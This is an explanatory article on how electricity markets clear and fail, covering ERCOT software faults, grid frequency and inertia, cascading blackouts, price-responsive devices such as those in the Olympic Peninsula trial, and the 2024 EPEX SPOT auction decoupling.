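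The software also had faults. For the first five days, some trades of reserve obligations never reached the settlement system. Some dispatch runs stopped short of the best solution, and ERCOT had to adjust the solver. In the first week of February, the day-ahead auction calculated some line limits from an outdated network model. ERCOT left the resulting prices uncorrected because it couldn't reconstruct the right limits. On 20 April, an optimization problem delayed a five-minute dispatch run by more than seven minutes. None of these faults appears to have interrupted supply.

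ERCOT's day-ahead auction is running late more often. In June 2026, ERCOT issued notices that the results for nine operating days would be late because the calculation was taking too long (ERCOT, 2026). One cause is a surge in point-to-point bids, which traders use to bet on the price difference between two nodes. Many of these bids are so far from any likely price that they have almost no chance of clearing, but the software still has to process them. ERCOT is now considering a fee for each bid.

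## What changes when the thing sold is electricity

Advertising platforms recover easily from errors because each auction is small, most errors are independent, an unfilled ad space does no harm, and refunds can repair much of the remaining damage. A power market is fairly similar on a quiet day: a dispatch run that selects a slightly expensive plant wastes a little money, and the next run can correct it. After a serious fault, however, all four conditions can fail within seconds.

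| | Search advertising | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | About five cents of revenue per search | Tens of thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour that customers need and don't get |
| Independence of errors | High, unless auctions share an order or a setting | Low, because all the equipment shares a network and a frequency |
| Default result | A page without ads | Falling frequency, then customers without power |
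| Repair | Credits and refunds | Easy for billing errors, partial at best for blackouts |
| Time limit | Under a second, but a late bid costs one sale | Seconds for automatic controls, minutes for the auction |
| Sellers | One platform with its own space to sell | Many plants, but sometimes only one that can serve a given place |
| Auctioneer's incentive | Keeps the revenue | Often a nonprofit, which gets the blame for blackouts |

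### What a missing megawatt-hour costs

Economists measure the harm of an outage by the value of lost load, which is the compensation customers would accept for losing power, divided by the energy they would have used. If a household would accept £10 for an hour without power, in which it would have used half a kilowatt-hour, its value of lost load is £20 per kilowatt-hour, or £20,000 per megawatt-hour. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* estimates £23,271 per megawatt-hour from a survey of customers. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) found about $35,000 per megawatt-hour for a one-hour outage across the Texas grid.

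An ad view costs a fraction of a cent. At $3 per thousand views, the middle of the market range when Google's yellow ad appeared, $35,000 buys almost 12 million views. Google earns the same amount, on average, from about 700,000 searches.

The value of lost load is also far above the price of electricity. Real-time energy in Texas averaged $26.69 per megawatt-hour in the months after the December 2025 software change. If the operator buys one megawatt-hour too many, it wastes about $27, but a shortfall of one megawatt-hour costs customers about 1,300 times as much. Spare capacity is therefore often good value. Non-spinning reserve in Texas cost $3.80 per megawatt for an hour in late December 2025, so a megawatt of reserve paid for itself if it had more than about a 1-in-9,000 chance of preventing the loss of a megawatt-hour.

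These averages hide large differences between customers, and NERA warns that values per megawatt-hour can mislead. Its survey found that customers care more about avoiding power cuts in winter than in summer. But they also use more electricity in winter, so the winter value per megawatt-hour is lower. An operator that relied on this figure alone would give customers less protection in the season when they most want it.

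### Seconds to restore the balance

When a power station fails, customers keep drawing as much power as before. The missing energy comes from the generators that are still running. These are heavy machines that spin in step with the grid's frequency, and they slow down as they give up their kinetic energy. Engineers call this stored energy inertia. It determines how fast the frequency falls:

rate of fall = f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

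Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power shortfall, and S is the rated capacity of the spinning machines. H is the inertia constant, which is how many seconds a machine could deliver its full rated power from its stored energy alone. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 2 to 7 seconds for typical power plants.

On a 50 Hz grid, 50 gigawatts (GW) of spinning machines with an inertia constant of 4 seconds store 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy. If the grid suddenly loses 1 GW of supply, the machines give up 1 gigawatt-second every second, or 0.5 percent of that energy. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so their speed falls by half that percentage. The frequency therefore drops by 0.25 percent, or 0.125 Hz, each second. If nothing responds, it is 1 Hz lower after eight seconds.

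A drop of that size is close to the limit. In Britain, automatic switches begin load shedding at 48.8 Hz (Bell, 2026, *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*). The example grid would reach that frequency in less than ten seconds. Below 47 Hz, generators may disconnect themselves, and the whole system would then probably collapse.

Smaller grids have even less time. Denholm and colleagues describe a 60 Hz grid with thirty identical 1 GW generators serving 30 GW of demand. If one generator fails, the frequency falls by 0.26 Hz per second and in about two seconds reaches 59.5 Hz, where most US grids begin load shedding. Many motors use less power as they slow down, but in this example all the effects of demand together add only about 0.4 seconds.

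A five-minute auction is too slow to correct such a fall. In the 50 GW example, the machines would use up their stored energy in 200 seconds, before the auction ran again, and they would have disconnected long before that. PICASSO clears far more often, but its five-minute delivery time is also too slow. Automatic controls at power stations and batteries have to act first. They measure the frequency themselves and adjust output without waiting for a bid or an instruction. European rules require this response to begin within 2 seconds and be fully delivered within 30, according to an analysis by the German university FAU (2025).

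Even that would be too slow for the example grid. If 1 GW of reserve began responding after 2 seconds and rose steadily to full output at 30 seconds, the frequency would fall toward 48 Hz, and load shedding would begin before it got there. Continental Europe can use slower reserves because losing 1 GW has less effect on its much larger grid. In the example grid, batteries that supplied the whole gigawatt one second after the failure would stop the fall at about 49.9 Hz.

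Grid operators can still use an auction to choose in advance which batteries and power stations stand ready, and to find cheaper power to replace the fast reserves after they have acted. If those reserves are in place, the auction can run a few minutes late. The seven-minute delay in Texas in April 2026 apparently did not interrupt anyone's supply.

### Customers who don't respond to the price

In principle, a shortage could also end if the price rose high enough that customers used less. But most customers don't see the real-time price, and those who do may not react quickly.

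The usual measure of how consumption responds to price is elasticity, the percentage change in consumption when the price rises by 1 percent. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (Kudela, Havranek and colleagues, 2026) combined 4,720 estimates from 462 studies, with data going back to 1934. After correction for journals' preference for clear results, the short-run elasticity was about −0.16. In the studies with the best methods, such as randomized experiments, it was −0.09. The paper found no increase in responsiveness over nine decades, despite better meters and more automation.

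Studies of wholesale prices and of households on special tariffs give a wider range. The table shows how high the price would have to go to cut demand by 10 percent if elasticity were the same at every price.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Price needed for a 10 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, hourly wholesale prices | −0.05 | 8.2 times normal |
| Best-designed short-run studies | −0.09 | 3.2 times normal |
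| All short-run studies, corrected | −0.16 | 1.9 times normal |
| British households, 2020–21 | −0.26 | 1.5 times normal |

The German figure comes from *How aggregate electricity demand responds to hourly wholesale price fluctuations* (Hirth, Khanna and Ruhnau), which attributes the response to industrial consumers. Scarazzato (2025) found an elasticity of −0.1 in Switzerland, but all of it came from storage systems and power plants, not end users.

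The British figure is the most encouraging. It comes from *Price Responsive Demand in Britain's Electricity Market* (Bobbio, Brandkamp and colleagues, 2021), which uses half-hourly data from households, including some whose tariff followed the wholesale price. People who choose such a tariff are probably more willing than most to adjust their electricity use, so the result may not apply to everyone.

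Kudela and colleagues' estimates may also understate flexibility, because they measure total consumption and miss customers who move their use from one hour to another. But their "short run" lasts up to about a year, and an operator facing a shortage needs a response within minutes. Kudela and colleagues conclude that prices alone have not produced flexible demand, so someone will have to build and pay for it through equipment and contracts.

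### How one failure causes others

A failed power line immediately changes the flow on other lines, whereas a late bid in one advertising auction has no effect on the next. Suppose three identical lines, each with a capacity of 100 megawatts (MW), connect two towns and carry 80 MW each, or 240 MW in total. If one fails, the other two have to carry 120 MW each. Unless the operator reduces the flow in time, protective equipment disconnects one of them, and the last line has to carry all 240 MW.

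The security limits in the clearing calculation prevent this. Here they would cap the total at 200 MW, although the lines could together carry 300 MW.

Real networks have many more paths, so the next failure may be far from the first. *Emergent failures and cascades in power grids* (2017) explains that any line failure redistributes the flows across the whole grid. According to *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I* (2020), the flow on a line can rise, fall or reverse during a cascade, and load shedding can make congestion worse on some lines. The same paper shows that a network's layout can also contain the damage. In its model, failures that don't split the network affect only lines in the same block, a closely connected part of the grid.

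On 4 July 2025, a wire broke on a 400-kilovolt line in the Czech Republic and started a cascade of failures. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), generation in one part of the system then fell unexpectedly, which overloaded other lines. One of them disconnected, and the affected area soon lost its last two connections to the rest of the grid. The area's grid collapsed because automatic load shedding could not make up for its large shortage of power. The sequence took about eight minutes and cut off about 28 percent of consumption, according to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025). MARI's scheduled clearing runs are fifteen minutes apart, so all of this could have happened between two of them.

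The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 developed faster. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists three groups of generator disconnections, about 2,000 MW in total, within 20 seconds. Four seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. The generators had disconnected because the voltage was too high, so load shedding, which corrects a shortage of power, could not stop the collapse.

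Failures can also coincide because they share a cause. Suppose two power stations each fail at random once a year. They would fail within ten minutes of each other about once in 26,000 years. But if one in a hundred of the first station's failures comes from a network fault that also disconnects the second, both will fail together about once a century. Bell notes that connected failures of this kind were involved in the events that triggered load shedding in Britain over the last 20 years. He also warns that many batteries and wind farms may use similar control software, so many sites could have the same design error.

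These connections show up in blackout statistics. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) cites studies from North America, China, New Zealand and Norway in which blackout sizes roughly follow a power law, meaning that large blackouts are rare but much more common than they would be if failures were independent. If, for example, outages ten times as large were ten times as rare, then out of 1,000 outages that each lose at least 1 megawatt-hour, about 900 would lose less than 10 megawatt-hours. Nine would lose between 100 and 1,000 megawatt-hours each, and together they would lose as much as the 900 smaller ones.

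A platform that runs a million independent auctions can predict its losses closely, but a grid operator cannot use past blackouts to do the same. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) points out that the largest event dominates the total in blackout data, and that the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet. Several years without a large blackout are therefore weak evidence about how bad the worst one could be.

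### Harm that a refund cannot undo

Power markets can fix purely financial errors much as advertising platforms do, by correcting the bill. Even a large advertising error can be refunded. Meta's overspending fault in 2023 cost advertisers at least tens of millions of dollars, roughly as much as a one-hour, 1 GW outage in Texas would cost by Brattle's figure, but Meta had received the misspent money and could return it. Nobody receives the value that a blackout destroys, so any compensation has to come from other funds.

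Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) explains that the value of lost load also omits some of the harm from long outages. The British network company includes additional household costs in its own estimates. Some losses, such as deaths, cannot be adequately priced. At least seven people died from indirect consequences of the Iberian blackout, three of them from carbon monoxide produced by emergency generators, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

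### Why market-run grids are usually reliable

Despite these dangers, grids that use auctions have worked well for decades. Bell reports that Britain's transmission system has hundreds of unplanned equipment outages a year but has had very few major losses of supply, and has never needed to restart after a complete collapse. NESO, the British system operator, reports in its *Winter Review and Consultation 2025-26* that it met all its operating and balancing requirements throughout the winter. In Texas, ERCOT (2026) describes reliability in 2025 as strong, although consumption grew by about 5.7 percent. NESO and ERCOT are judging their own performance, and one good year proves little, but Australia has run its five-minute auction since 1998.

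This record is good evidence that auctions are compatible with reliability, but not that auctions would be reliable on their own, because they work within security limits that engineers set, and automatic controls act between auction runs.

Newer equipment can also loosen the physical limits. Inertia gives slow mechanical plants time to respond, so a grid with faster reserves needs less of it. Bell writes that "any store of energy will do", provided there is enough and the grid can use it quickly. Britain buys fast response from batteries at auction, typically choosing about 2,000 MW from about 5,000 MW on offer. Texas lets some noncritical customers disconnect automatically when the frequency falls. Denholm and colleagues credit such low-cost measures with helping Texas remain reliable in 2019 even when wind supplied a record 58 percent of its power. But batteries have to detect a change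 before they can respond, and they cannot supply power once they are empty.

Operators may buy too much reserve because they get the blame for a blackout but pass the cost of reserves on to customers. The *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) by Potomac Economics, which monitors the Texas market, finds that reserve targets have risen considerably since 2020 and are now well beyond the level at which more reserve would help prevent load shedding. If that is right, the extra reserve is poor value even at a few dollars per megawatt.

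Caution also makes rules slow to change. An advertising platform can test a new setting on 1 percent of its traffic, but all customers on a grid share the same frequency, so an operator cannot test lower inertia on only a few of them. In March 2025, NESO proposed lowering Britain's minimum inertia from 120 to 102 gigawatt-seconds, which it expected to save £96 million a year. By the formula above, the frequency would then fall by about 0.25 Hz per second after a 1 GW loss, instead of 0.21.

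Bell, who reviewed the proposal for the energy regulator Ofgem, broadly agreed that costs could come down without unduly increasing risk, but wanted clearer evidence. In a supplementary report submitted on 31 March 2026, more than a year after the original proposal, NESO said the change would not materially increase the risk and recommended buying another 200 MW of fast response as well. NESO was then still waiting for Ofgem's decision, according to its *Frequency Risk and Control Report (FRCR)*.

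Flexible demand could reduce the need for reserves, but it can also create new correlated errors, because many car chargers and heaters following the same price may switch on at the same moment. Bell understands that this effect is already visible in Britain's frequency measurements, though it is still too small to require much extra reserve.

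## Devices that bid for power, and when their responses become unstable

A car charger or heater can submit a bid before the auction clears, so that the auction's calculation includes its response to price. Or it can wait for the operator to post a price and then change its consumption, which the operator learns about only afterward. Posting a price is simpler and cheaper, but if enough devices react to it, price and demand can drive each other into wider and wider swings.

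### Prices as control signals

Market-based control is engineers' term for using prices to coordinate machines. Each machine has a small program that bids for a shared resource, and the clearing price determines how much the machine gets. The price may be real money or just a number used as a signal, as Kok, Roossien and colleagues explain in *Information and Communication Infrastructure for Future Power Grids* (2011).

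In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described an early auction for time on a shared computer, in which people with more important projects had more money to spend. In the mid-1990s Huberman and Clearwater used a market to cool an office building. Programs representing the offices bid for cold air, and the two researchers reported better results than with conventional controls.

*Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011; first published in 1999) tested this claim by simulating 100 offices on one cold-air pipe. The market beat separate controllers in each office, but the bidding programs had shared their temperatures before the auction, and the separate controllers had no such information. Once the controllers had the building's average temperatures, they beat the market. The score, taken from Huberman and Clearwater's work, measured only how evenly the offices missed their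 target temperatures, so a building that was ten degrees too hot everywhere could have scored perfectly.

Ygge and Akkermans then designed a better market, in which each office used only its own data and stated how much cold air it wanted at each price. This market did as well as the informed controllers. The result assumes that no office can move the price by itself and that the building's overall goal is the sum of the offices' separate goals. Even then, the market is no more accurate than good central control, but nobody has to collect all the data in one place, and devices can join or leave without a redesign.

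In *Survivability through Market-Based Adaptivity*, Eggleston, Jamin and colleagues describe MARX, a University of Michigan project that tried similar markets in computer networks. It aimed to help a network survive an attack by moving its remaining resources to the most valuable uses. One of the markets chose which packet of data a busy router would forward next. If the router always picked the highest bid, low bidders might never get through, so the researchers also tried a lottery in which a higher bid only improved a packet's chances. Heaters in a power market can avoid this problem if their bids rise as the room gets colder.

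PowerMatcher, which researchers at the Dutch energy institute ECN began developing in 2004, applies market-based control to electricity. Each device has a program that submits a bid listing how much power the device would use or produce at each price. Other programs, called concentrators, add up the bids from groups of devices and pass on the totals. Doubling the number of devices adds only one more step of addition. A freezer bids for full power at any price when it is too warm, and for none when it is too cold. In between, it bids for full power up to a maximum price, which rises with its temperature.

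### From room temperature to a bid

Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007), in *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects*, give the formula that thermostats used in a trial on Washington State's Olympic Peninsula. For cooling, it is:

bid = A + (T − T₀) × c × σ ÷ (M − T₀)

A and σ are the average and standard deviation of the price over the past 24 hours. T is the room temperature, T₀ is the temperature the occupant prefers, and M is the highest temperature the occupant accepts. The factor c is larger for occupants who choose comfort over savings.

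Suppose A is $50 per megawatt-hour, σ is $10 and c is 2. The occupant prefers 22°C and accepts up to 24°C. When the room is at 23°C, the thermostat bids $60. After the auction, it applies the formula in reverse to convert the clearing price into a new temperature setting. A price of $55 gives a setting of 22.5°C, so the air conditioner runs. A price of $65 gives 23.5°C, so it stays off. The room then warms, which raises the next bid.

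Occupants chose a temperature and a comfort setting with a name such as "balanced economy". The software then placed the bids, so occupants did not have to understand how the bidding worked.

### The Olympic Peninsula trial

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran the trial from early 2006 to March 2007, in an area where the transmission lines might soon be unable to meet winter demand. It recruited 112 homes, a few of them in Oregon, and divided them into four groups. One group had a fixed price, one had a time-of-use tariff with higher prices at set hours, one had a real-time price that changed every five minutes, and one was a control group. Only the real-time homes, about 28 percent of the total, had thermostats that bid. Five municipal water pumps, a laboratory building, two diesel generators, a small turbine and some simulated generators also took part.

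These sites were on different circuits, but the laboratory treated them as if they shared one feeder, the line that supplies a neighborhood. It limited how much power this imaginary feeder could import, first to 1,500 kilowatts (kW), then to 500 kW from 22 September 2006, and to 750 kW from 8 December. The homes' ordinary bills did not change, but each household also received an account with real money in it. The project deducted the cost of the home's power at the experimental price, and the household kept whatever was left.

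Most of the time, demand was below the limit and the price stayed close to the wholesale price. When demand reached the limit, the price rose until enough thermostats and pumps dropped out, so consumption stayed flat while the price varied. If the price rose far enough, a generator started, and consumption could grow again.

| Import limit | Cut in peak consumption | Average cut in weekly peak imports |
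|---|---|---|
| 750 kW (winter) | about 5% | 19% |
| 500 kW (autumn) | about 20% | 30% |

Imports fell more than consumption because local generators supplied part of the demand. Hammerstrom and colleagues used the bids to estimate what the devices would have consumed at the average price, and measured both cuts against that estimate. With the 1,500 kW limit, which was too high to have an effect, peak consumption was about 5 percent above the estimate, and the researchers could not explain why. The 5 percent cut in winter is therefore weak evidence, but the 20 percent cut in autumn is more convincing.

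Imports exceeded the limit in only one of more than 100,000 auctions, by 20 kW for five minutes. Missing meter readings weaken this result. On average, only 55 to 80 percent of the expected readings arrived, depending on the group, and the market left out any home whose meter had not reported in the previous five minutes. On a real feeder, those homes would still have been drawing power.

The thermostat controls did not work properly at first, so the real-time homes were in effect part of the control group in April 2006. A fault in the water-heater controls annoyed several households so much that they switched off price control for their heaters and left it off after the repair. Some people complained that cheap power at night was overheating their homes. The operators of the water pumps worried that the market would let their reservoirs run low, and accepted it only after the laboratory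 agreed that the pumps would stop offering to switch off once the water was more than three feet below full.

Still, most households liked the scheme, and 73 percent said they would choose a price-responsive contract in the future. In the final survey, 55 percent did not remember which group they had been in, which suggests that the savings came mostly from the automation.

A later, much larger American trial began in 2010 and coordinated flexible demand from 11 utilities in five states, according to *A Compilation of Success Stories* by BPA, the federal agency that sells and transmits power in the Northwest. Battelle Memorial Institute's *Pacific Northwest Smart Grid Demonstration Project Technology Performance Report* (2015) gives the cost as $179 million. White (2015) reports that the technologies could improve efficiency and might reduce costs, but that the project's leaders wanted more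 research before utilities used them across the country. In the Netherlands, Kok and colleagues report that the first two versions of PowerMatcher went through field experiments, and that they planned more for the third.

The Olympic Peninsula trial could not test whether homes that respond to prices would disturb the wholesale market, because it included too few homes and took its wholesale prices from the previous day's records.

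### How a posted price can amplify an error

Suppose an operator posts a new price every five minutes, based on demand in the previous five minutes. Each extra megawatt (MW) of demand raises the next price by k dollars, and each extra dollar reduces demand by b megawatts. Let p be the amount by which the price is too high, compared with the price that would balance supply and demand, and let d be the amount by which demand is too high. Then:

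d now = −b × p now

next p = k × d now = −kb × p now

Each round multiplies the error by −kb. The minus sign makes the price alternate between too high and too low, and the size of kb determines whether the swings shrink or grow.

| Round | kb = 0.5 | kb = 1 | kb = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | −10 | −12 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10 | 14.4 |
| 3 | −1.3 | −10 | −17.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 10 | 20.7 |

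Suppose k is 0.5 and b is 2.4, so kb is 1.2. A price that is $10 too high cuts demand by 24 MW. The next price is therefore $12 too low, and demand rises to 28.8 MW above normal. Demand has jumped by almost 53 MW in one five-minute step, and reserves have to cover the change because the operator did not expect it. The swings stop growing when the price reaches a cap or the devices have nothing left to switch, but they can continue at that size. Autobidders with too large a step size overshoot similarly, and can become chaotic.

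*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) extends this result to supply and demand curves of almost any shape. In its basic model, the operator also assumes that demand in the next period will equal demand in the last. The paper proves that the market is stable if the price elasticity of demand divided by that of supply, ignoring the sign, stays below 1 at every price. If the curves are straight lines, the ratio of their slopes is enough. Demand changes by b megawatts per dollar and supply by 1/k, so the ratio is kb.

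Customers respond weakly to prices, which is a drawback in a shortage but helps keep this feedback under control. At an elasticity of −0.09, the figure from the best-designed studies, the ratio exceeds 1 only if producing 1 percent more power raises the price by more than about 11 percent. This can happen when nearly every plant is already running, but not on an ordinary day. Automated chargers and batteries would make demand more elastic, so a smaller price increase would push the ratio above 1. Roozbehani and colleagues warn that these devices are likely to make prices more volatile if customers simply receive the wholesale price.

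A reasonable design choice in the Olympic Peninsula thermostats can increase b. Their formula measures price changes relative to recent volatility, σ. With the numbers used earlier, a $5 increase raises the temperature setting by 0.5°C when σ is $10, but by 1°C when σ is $5. Hammerstrom and colleagues noticed the greater sensitivity on days when the feeder had capacity to spare. Their thermostats submitted bids, so the auction could account for this sensitivity. If similar thermostats only followed a posted price, they would react most strongly to a disturbance after a long calm period.

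### When every device follows the same signal

Demand can also jump without any feedback. Suppose 10,000 electric cars each need two hours of charging at 7 kW. If they start at random times over eight hours, about 2,500 charge at once and draw 17.5 MW. If a cheap tariff begins at midnight and every charger is set to start then, all 10,000 draw 70 MW together.

The Olympic Peninsula trial measured this effect on a small scale. The time-of-use homes paid more than five times as much for electricity at peak hours as at other times, and their consumption changed abruptly when each peak period began and ended. On autumn weekends, when people got up later, the fixed hours may even have raised the peak. Overall, though, these homes reduced their average peaks more than any other group.

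The trial also measured a rebound. In the first week of December 2006, cold weather and the 500 kW limit left many heaters short of power. When the laboratory raised the limit on 8 December, consumption stayed above estimated normal demand for nearly half a day, apparently because the heaters were catching up. Bidding did not prevent this, because each bid covered only the next five minutes.

### Remedies and what they cost

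Bids do prevent the growing swings, because the auction can calculate how the devices will respond before it sets the price. If customers in the unstable example, where k is 0.5 and b is 2.4, switched on another 22 MW of lights and ovens, an auction with bids would immediately raise the price by $5. The flexible devices would then use 12 MW less, leaving 10 MW of extra demand, which is the amount that raises the price by $5 when k is 0.5. An operator that posted prices would first raise the price by $11, then drop it to $2.20 below the original level, and then raise it to $13.64 above that level.

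Chassin (2014), one of the researchers on the Olympic Peninsula trial, patented a market of this kind in *Electric power grid control using a market-based resource allocation system*. Consumers state the most they would pay, and suppliers state the least they would accept. The main drawback is that every device needs a reliable two-way connection. Some devices also lack the information to bid. The trial's water heaters had no temperature reading that the software could use, so they could only react to the price. Owners may also profit from dishonest bids.

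An operator can get part of the benefit by estimating how customers will respond. If its estimate captures only half of the true response in the unstable example, each round multiplies the error by about −0.4 instead of −1.2:

−(1.2 − 0.6) ÷ (1 + 0.6) = −0.375

This requires no new equipment in homes, but the operator has to update the estimate as the weather changes and people buy new devices. A poor estimate may not stop the swings.

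Slower reactions also help. Suppose each device moves only halfway toward the consumption it would choose at the posted price. The multiplier then becomes 1 − 0.5 × (1 + kb), or −0.1 in the unstable example, so a demand error of 10 MW shrinks to −1 and then to 0.1. A fixed ramp limit, which caps the change in demand per round, is less effective. With a limit of 4 MW, the same error falls to 6 and then 2, but then alternates between −2 and 2 indefinitely.

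The drawback is that slow devices also respond slowly in a real shortage, so batteries that sell emergency reserves would need an exemption. The trial's water pumps had their own time limits to protect them from wear. After the market switched a pump off and released it, the controls waited at least 15 minutes before switching it off again, so the pump could not help in three successive auctions.

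Random delays have much the same effect as slower reactions. If a random half of the devices respond in each round, total demand moves about half as far as it would if they all did. The trial's water heaters used a similar method, switching off with a probability that rose with the price. At one setting, about 34 percent of them switched off when the price was one standard deviation above average, and about 48 percent when it was two. This made their combined response gradual, even though each heater could only be on or off. But because the software had no temperature reading, it was as likely to switch off a heater with a cold tank as one with a hot tank.

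For car chargers, a short random delay makes the jump less abrupt but does not lower the peak. If the 10,000 cars start at random times between midnight and 00:30, demand rises by about 2.3 MW a minute but still reaches 70 MW, because no car has finished charging by then. Spreading the starts over six hours lowers the peak to about 23 MW, but one car in six would then start after 5:00 and not be fully charged by 7:00.

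Devices that respond to a shared price can also overload a local line even when the grid as a whole has plenty of power. If a street has 100 cars that each charge at 7 kW, and its transformer can supply only 400 kW to them, at most 57 can charge at once. The auction can include this limit, as the Olympic Peninsula market did for its imaginary feeder, and raise the price on that street until enough chargers drop out. The operator then needs measurements from every such line, and people on a crowded street pay more than people a few streets away.

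Devices also need limits that protect their owners, such as a maximum freezer temperature or a minimum reservoir level. These limits make people more willing to take part, but they reduce flexibility when the grid most needs it. A freezer that has reached its maximum temperature will buy power at any price, and after a long shortage many freezers may reach that limit at the same time. In the cold week before 8 December 2006, few of the trial's devices could wait any longer, so consumption stayed close to what it would have been without the market.

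## Failures of clearing software: two European cases

Two European power markets have had serious problems since 2024 even though their clearing algorithms worked as designed. In June 2024 an exchange could not deliver its customers' bids to the joint day-ahead auction in time, and the replacement auctions produced Germany's highest hourly price ever. In March 2025 the Nordic countries began using an algorithm to choose which balancing bids to use. The grid's frequency became steadier, but prices swung far more.

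### A software upgrade on the morning of an auction

Several power exchanges may compete for bids in the same country. Each collects its customers' bids for Europe's joint day-ahead auction in an order book and sends it at noon to the shared software that runs Euphemia.

On 25 June 2024 one of these exchanges, EPEX SPOT, upgraded its auction system, and at 10:08 its customers lost access. EPEX SPOT's *Information on the Market Incident of 25.6.2024* (2024) explains that the exchange switched off the new feature, but a connection problem then kept the system too slow to use.

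According to the official incident report (SDAC, 2024), EPEX SPOT alerted OMIE, the Spanish exchange coordinating the auction, at 11:30. The exchanges agreed to keep their order books open until 12:20, but the fault remained, and at 12:40 they warned the market that some areas might have to drop out. At 13:05 EPEX SPOT ran out of time and the other exchanges went ahead without it, which the industry calls a partial decoupling. EPEX SPOT's system recovered 33 minutes later, at 13:38.

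Waiting for EPEX SPOT would have been risky, because at 13:05 nobody knew when the system would recover. EPEX SPOT's customers later had about an hour to enter their bids, and the other exchanges needed 44 minutes from closing their order books to confirming the results. A joint auction with those timings would have finished at about 15:22, leaving about eight minutes to deal with any further fault before the 15:30 deadline for companies in the Core region to send their schedules to the grid operators. Nord Pool's *Day ahead incident update partial decoupling of Core and Nordic/Baltic regions* (2024) describes the Core region as 13 countries in western and central Europe.

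### Why Germany's price reached €2,325.83

A fallback is a procedure prepared in advance that replaces the normal auction when it cannot finish in time. Here the fallback split the market into three parts:

| Part of the market | How it cleared | Final results |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges that stayed coupled | One joint auction, with the cross-border capacity that remained available | 14:09 |
| EPEX SPOT's customers in the Core region | A separate auction in each of six price zones, with no cross-border capacity | 15:06 |
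| Nordic and Baltic countries | One regional auction, shared by EPEX SPOT and a rival exchange, Nord Pool | 17:40 |

EPEX SPOT's German auction could therefore use neither imports nor offers that German power stations had made on other exchanges. Suppose, for example, that buyers on one exchange need 100 megawatts (MW) at any price. Sellers there offer 80 MW at €50 per megawatt-hour, 15 MW at €200 and 10 MW at €2,000. A neighboring country offers another 40 MW at €60.

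In a joint auction, the buyers take the 80 MW at €50 and import 20 MW, so the price is €60. In a separate auction, they need all of the first two local offers and 5 MW of the third, so the price is €2,000. The third offer supplies 5 percent of the power but sets the price for all of it, and the bill for the hour rises from €6,000 to €200,000.

The real German price for one hour of 26 June was €2,325.83 per megawatt-hour, according to pv magazine's *Germany records highest hourly electricity price in history*. EPEX SPOT and SDAC confirm that Germany had two prices that day, but neither gives the coupled price for that hour. EPEX SPOT says only that the two sets of prices "diverged significantly", especially in Germany, Austria and France. For a rough comparison, pv magazine's figures imply that the German price averaged about €81 in the previous week. The record was almost 29 times as high,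 although a peak hour usually costs more than the average.

Even the coupled price would not show what power would have cost on a normal day. The exchanges that stayed coupled had all the capacity on the lines inside the Core region, and EPEX SPOT says this affected their prices too. The decoupling halted international exchanges of electricity only in EPEX SPOT's separate auctions, though pv magazine reports the halt without this limit.

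Traders could have narrowed the gap by buying power in the coupled auction and reselling it at EPEX SPOT. But the coupled order books reopened only from 13:10 to 13:25, when EPEX SPOT's system was still barely usable and nobody knew how high its prices would go.

### Cable rights that companies bought and did not use

The fallback used shadow auctions for the cables between the Nordic and Core regions. Normally, the joint auction allocates power and line capacity together. In a shadow auction, a company buys only the right to use a cable, and must separately buy power at one end and sell it at the other.

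The Joint Allocation Office, which runs these auctions, received confusing instructions. The first warning left out some of the affected cables, and the message that declared the decoupling named the wrong ones. The office did not have the correct list until 13:16. Shadow auction results normally arrive between 13:05 and 13:10, leaving companies time to adjust their bids. This time, one of the five sets of results went out at 13:24, and the other four went out after the coupled order books had closed at 13:25.

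Companies hardly used the capacity they won. On the cable from Norway to the Netherlands, they bought rights to between 425 and 490 MW in every hour of the day and scheduled no power. From Norway to Germany, they used about 15 percent of what they had bought. Late results probably contributed, and so did the order of the auctions. A company had to sell its power in Germany or the Netherlands hours before the Nordic auction set the price it would pay in Norway.

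The grid operators earned €82,648 from the shadow auctions. They paid about €990,000 in compensation to companies that had bought long-term rights to the same group of cables.

### Safe supply at the wrong price

SDAC found no grid security problem anywhere in Europe. EPEX SPOT published its Core results 24 minutes before the deadline for schedules, so the grid operators still learned in time which companies planned to produce and consume power. Trading volume in the separate auctions was also about the same as on previous days. But under the fallback, buyers in the same country paid very different prices for the same hour depending on which exchange they used.

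The Nordic fallback avoided this problem. If one exchange drops out of the joint auction, all the Nordic and Baltic markets stay together and can wait until as late as 20:00. EPEX SPOT had repaired its system long before then, so it and Nord Pool could combine their bids and publish one price for each zone. Splitting the market therefore caused Germany's extreme price, which the software fault had not made inevitable. The Core region could copy the Nordic approach only if its grid operators and plant owners could work with much later schedules.

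The fault also disrupted the intraday auctions, in which companies normally correct their day-ahead positions. The exchanges cancelled the 10:00 auction on 25 June. EPEX SPOT's customers then missed the 15:00 auction, the first chance to trade again for the following day, because the Nordic fallback was still running. Later auctions ran as usual.

### One decoupling in about 700 sessions

SDAC counted the June 2024 incident as the sixth partial decoupling in more than 3,700 sessions since February 2014, or about one in 620. In its *CACM Annual Report 2025*, the NEMO Committee, which represents the exchanges that run the auction, reported no further decouplings in 2024 or 2025. That lowers the rate to about one in 700 by the end of 2025. No new case appears in the committee's minutes for the first quarter of 2026 (NEMO Committee, 2026).

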